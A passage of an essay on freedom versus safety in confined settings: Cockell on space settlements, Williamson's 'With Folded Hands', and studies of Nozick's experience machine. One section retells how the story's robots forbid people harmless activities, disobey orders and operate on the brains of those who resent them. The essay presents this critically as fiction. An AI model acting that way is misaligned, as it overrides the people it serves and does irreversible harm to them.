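Cockell wants settlements designed with this danger in mind. In a talk described in Ground Based Space Matters' *Freedom Engineering* (2021), he suggests that engineers account for liberty in their designs, as they already do for hazards. He is especially worried about a monopoly on oxygen, so he favours institutions that encourage competition. In a tongue-in-cheek poster shown in Space Settlement Progress' *Freedom Engineering in Space*, he urges settlers to grow plants for oxygen instead of relying on central facilities. He has also proposed free access to information about the oxygen supply, and spacesuits that are plentiful, reliable and easy to put on.

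Some of these measures would also improve safety. Suppose a settlement has two oxygen plants, each able to supply everybody and each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same year is one in a million. The second plant also gives settlers another source of oxygen if the owner of the first makes threats. But it costs money, two owners can collude, and a power cut could stop both plants at once. Private suits are more likely to involve a trade-off with safety, because a settler who can leave without permission can also get lost without anyone knowing.

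Writing about his book *Interplanetary Liberty*, Cockell (2022) also accepts that central power is inevitable in space settlements, because anarchy would lead to disaster where the environment kills instantly. If one careless person can let the air out of a building, the others are entitled to stop him before he does it. Mill's harm principle therefore supports strict rules about airlocks, but not about everything else. A government that can search rooms for anything that might damage the air supply can also find political pamphlets, and officials may be tempted to treat criticism as a danger to the whole settlement.

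Cockell's warning is a prediction, since nobody has yet lived in a permanent settlement in space. Dependence alone does not produce tyranny on Earth. Most people in cities could not get clean water without a utility company, but courts, elections and the possibility of moving away stop the company from ruling them. The settlement's rulers would also depend on the technicians who ran the oxygen plant, who could refuse to work. This might restrain the rulers, or it might only give the technicians power over everyone else. Cockell also thinks that protecting freedom in such a place might require so many laws and institutions that they would themselves become a kind of despotism.

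### The machines in "With Folded Hands"

In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", published in the American science fiction magazine Astounding in 1947, a rival opens a shop in the town where Underhill sells household robots. The shop's new machines, called humanoids, have the motto "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." They do all the work and ask for nothing in return, but they will not let people drive, use sharp tools or do anything else that might hurt them. By the end, people can do little except sit with folded hands. Kirkus Reviews, in its review of *The Humanoids*, wrote that the machines forbid anything "dangerous, exciting, or new".

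The humanoids follow something close to a life-first rule, but they try to prevent every kind of injury, not only death. They disobey any order that conflicts with protecting people from harm, so in practice they obey very few. They have no wish for power, and nobody can bribe or persuade them. Protests, budgets or their own common sense eventually stop human officials who drift towards stricter rules, and the story shows what the same drift would look like without those limits.

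Counting unhappiness as a harm might not prevent this outcome, because an authority can reduce unhappiness by altering people's minds instead of their circumstances. The humanoids notice that people are miserable and choose surgery because it is easier. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* describes how they operate on the brains of people who resent protection, removing both the impulse to rebel and the memory of rebelling. The patients then sincerely say that they are happy, which is an extreme version of adaptive preferences.

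Williamson's story shows that a safety rule can cover contentment as well and still give nobody more freedom. It cannot show how likely such an outcome is. Williamson chose a rule without exceptions and gave it to machines that never tire, so we can infer little from the ending about a nursing home that uses too many bed rails.

### The experience machine

The humanoids' patients are contented, so whether anything is wrong with their lives depends partly on whether there is more to a good life than how it feels. Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment from 1974, tests this. The machine could give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank, unaware that they were unreal. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, philosophers long regarded the example as a decisive argument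 against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly. If hedonism were true, people should want to connect to the machine. Most refuse, and the best explanation seemed to be that living in contact with reality matters in itself.

Experiments have weakened that argument. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put Nozick's question to 79 first-year students, and 66 (84 percent) preferred reality. But the Internet Encyclopedia reports that about a third of those who refused had disregarded part of the scenario, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Some cited responsibilities to other people, although Nozick had asked readers to set these aside.

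Felipe De Brigard, a philosopher at Duke University, reversed the question by telling participants that they were already in a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. When their real life was in a maximum-security prison, only 3 of 24 chose reality. This figure proves little by itself, since almost anyone would avoid prison. In another version, which *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) also describes, he told participants that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, and about half still preferred to stay in the machine. This result is more informative, because nearly all of them should have left if contact with reality were what people cared about most.

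De Brigard attributes the usual answer to status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for things as they are. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) also mentions risk aversion. Weijers tried to reduce the bias by asking about a stranger who had already spent half his life in the machine, and 55 percent thought the stranger should choose the machine, about 40 percentage points more than for Nozick's original question. By Weijers's breakdown, balancing the stranger's past between the machine and reality accounted for only about 12 of those points. The rest came from asking about somebody else and removing other distractions, so attachment to the status quo explains only part of the usual answer.

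Preferring to stay in the machine may not always be a bias. Basil Smith criticised De Brigard's small samples and pointed out that leaving the machine would mean losing everyone the participants knew. A person who stays for the sake of her family is not necessarily irrational, even if her family turns out to be simulated. Weijers concluded that his improved scenario gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter.

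When people in controlled environments are surveyed about their rules, their answers may reflect what they are used to. Weijers describes a field study in which electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group already had an expensive, reliable service and another had a cheaper, less reliable one. About 60 percent of each group chose the option labelled as its own, and only 6 percent wanted what the other group had. The station's residents might well do the same, preferring locked or open doors depending on which they already have. A director could check by also surveying a similar station with different rules. If both groups prefer what they have, neither survey shows which rules are better.

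Nozick's machine is voluntary, so his example doesn't address who may impose such a life. The students who rejected the machine gave no reason to stop others from using it.

### When strict rules are easier to justify

A volunteer who reads the station's rules before signing up for a winter has less to complain about than a prisoner or a child born at the station. But she has consented only to the rules she read. If she agreed to Supervised and the director locks the door in June, her agreement does not justify the locked door. Consent on entry therefore gives little support to rules that have gradually tightened. A contract that let the director impose any rule would give the director a stronger formal justification, but it would start to resemble the slavery contract that Mill thought should not be enforced.

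Being free to leave helps only if a person can afford it and has somewhere to go. The usual launch window between Mars and Earth opens about every 26 months, so a settler who objected to a new rule might have to live under it for two years. A real chance to leave also helps people who stay, because a director who needs workers will hesitate to drive them away. But if the most adventurous residents leave first, those who remain will probably vote for stricter rules.

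Danger to others is the best reason for a rule that nobody can opt out of, but a habitat director's right to regulate airlock use does not by itself include the right to forbid a solitary walk. A hunger strike normally endangers only the striker, so danger to others does not justify force-feeding him.

When a person lacks the capacity to decide, somebody else has to weigh her freedom against her safety. Many residents in the German trial may have lacked this capacity. The law may then allow a nurse to use a restraint belt without the resident's agreement, but the nurse still needs evidence that it will do more good than harm. The evidence matters most for these residents, because a restraint they have not chosen can be justified only by its benefits to them or by the protection of others.

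People who help make the rules are better placed to stop them from tightening, because they know what it is like to live under them. Prisoners rarely have a say, which is partly why some go on hunger strike. Residents who can vote may still choose badly, and a cautious majority can confine everyone else. Outvoted residents of an ordinary town could move, but those on the station must live with the result until the relief ship comes, so they need some protection that a majority cannot vote away, such as a fixed number of outings a month.
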